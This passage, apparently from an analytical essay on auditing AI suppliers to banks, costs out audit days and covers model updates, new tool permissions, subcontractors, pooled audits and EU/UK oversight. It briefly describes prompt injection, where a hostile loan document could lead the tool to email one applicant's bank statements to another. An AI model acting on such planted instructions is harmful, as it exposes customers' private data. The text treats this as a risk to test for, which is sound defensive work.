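| Does the bank check the model's text before storing it? | Nothing | Review the code and try harmful outputs | 1 | 1 |
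| **Total** | | | **20** | **10** |

The report halves the work, but seven of the ten remaining days go to questions that it does not address. Some work remains even on the four of the seven questions that an auditor who counted the supplier's controls might think the bank had covered. The test with hostile documents, which is the most specific to AI, takes as long as before.

### When the report is no longer enough

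On 1 December the provider replaces the model. The findings about servers and staff access probably still hold, although they do not cover anything after September. The provider may state in a letter that nothing important has changed since then, but no accountant has tested that claim. The four-day test with hostile documents is out of date because it tested the old model's behaviour. The tool may also have started to misread some figures. Shelby calls this "silent degradation" because a monitor that only checks whether the service is running will not detect it.

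If the provider updated the model six times a year, repeating the full test each time would take 24 days, more than the original audit from scratch. The bank could instead run a fixed set of ordinary and hostile documents after every update, at half a day each, and repeat the full test once a year, for a total of seven days. The fixed set would catch an old weakness that returned or a sudden loss of accuracy, but it would be poor at finding new attacks. As described earlier, a trained attacker broke into models that had resisted a standard injection almost every time.

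A new permission can matter more than a new model. Suppose the bank lets the loan tool email applicants to request missing documents. The provider hasn't changed anything, so its report is as accurate as before. But a hostile document that could at worst have altered a figure a clerk would check might now make the tool send one applicant's bank statements to another. The auditor should repeat the tests of hostile documents and file access, which take six days, and add a test of the limits on whom the tool can email and what it can attach.

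The third change is that the provider starts using another company to turn scanned pages into text, so the bank's loan documents pass through servers that the accountant never tested. The provider hired this company after September, so the report doesn't mention it. If the report had listed the company as excluded from its testing, the auditor would at least have known to ask for the company's own assurance report. The bank would learn of the change only if its contract required notice. The auditor then has to find out what the company stores, for how long, and who can read it. If nobody will answer, the bank can convert the scans itself.

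Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions fail. They combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with a new review after each major release or incident and automated monitoring of the rest. This would have flagged the new model and perhaps the subcontractor, but the bank would still have to monitor its own permissions.

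### Burden, blind spots and large incumbents

Providers can reasonably object to answering the same questions repeatedly. If 100 banks each used their contractual right to a five-day inspection every year, the provider would host 500 days of inspections, or about two inspections on any working day. One pooled inspection of 15 days could replace them. Each bank might then need a day to check that the results fit its own application, for a total of 115 days, only 15 of which would involve the provider. Pooling does not help much with checking each bank's own configuration, but the provider could not have answered questions about that anyway.

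A shared audit also creates a common-cause failure, because every customer misses whatever the audit team missed. Suppose a deep audit has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. Adding a second, independent team would reduce the chance that both miss it to 9%, but two teams with the same checklist might do little better than one. Sending 100 separate questionnaires instead is not obviously safer. If each had a 1% chance of revealing the flaw and they were fully independent, all 100 would still miss it 37% of the time, and real questionnaires tend to repeat the same questions, which makes a miss more likely. It makes more sense to pool most of the effort and reserve some for a second team with different methods. Individual customers should also keep their right to test, since one of them may use the service in a way the shared auditors never considered. Customers who cut their own tests in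 response to a shared audit would make the blind spots worse.

Finally, oversight may strengthen the companies it singles out. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes an argument that the EU's framework makes large technology companies partners in regulation, because officials depend on their infrastructure and expertise. Customers could also see designation as a sign of quality. AI companies have shown interest in joining the DORA regime, which is consistent with this, though they may simply prefer one supervisor to hundreds of separate inspections.

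Designation also has drawbacks for suppliers. Under DORA, designated suppliers pay for their oversight, and British regulators are seeking views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their own oversight costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Smaller competitors avoid these charges. British rules also bar a designated company from presenting its status as a regulator's endorsement.

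Reusable reports may favour large firms more than designation does. In the loan tool example, the bank's auditor spends ten days on a supplier with a report and 20 on one without, so a small supplier that cannot afford an accountant's report is at a disadvantage however secure its service is. Its customers could split the cost of a narrower audit that covers only the controls they depend on. For a transcription service with five hospitals as customers, an audit of the hosting and stored recordings might take eight days, so each hospital would pay for less than two.
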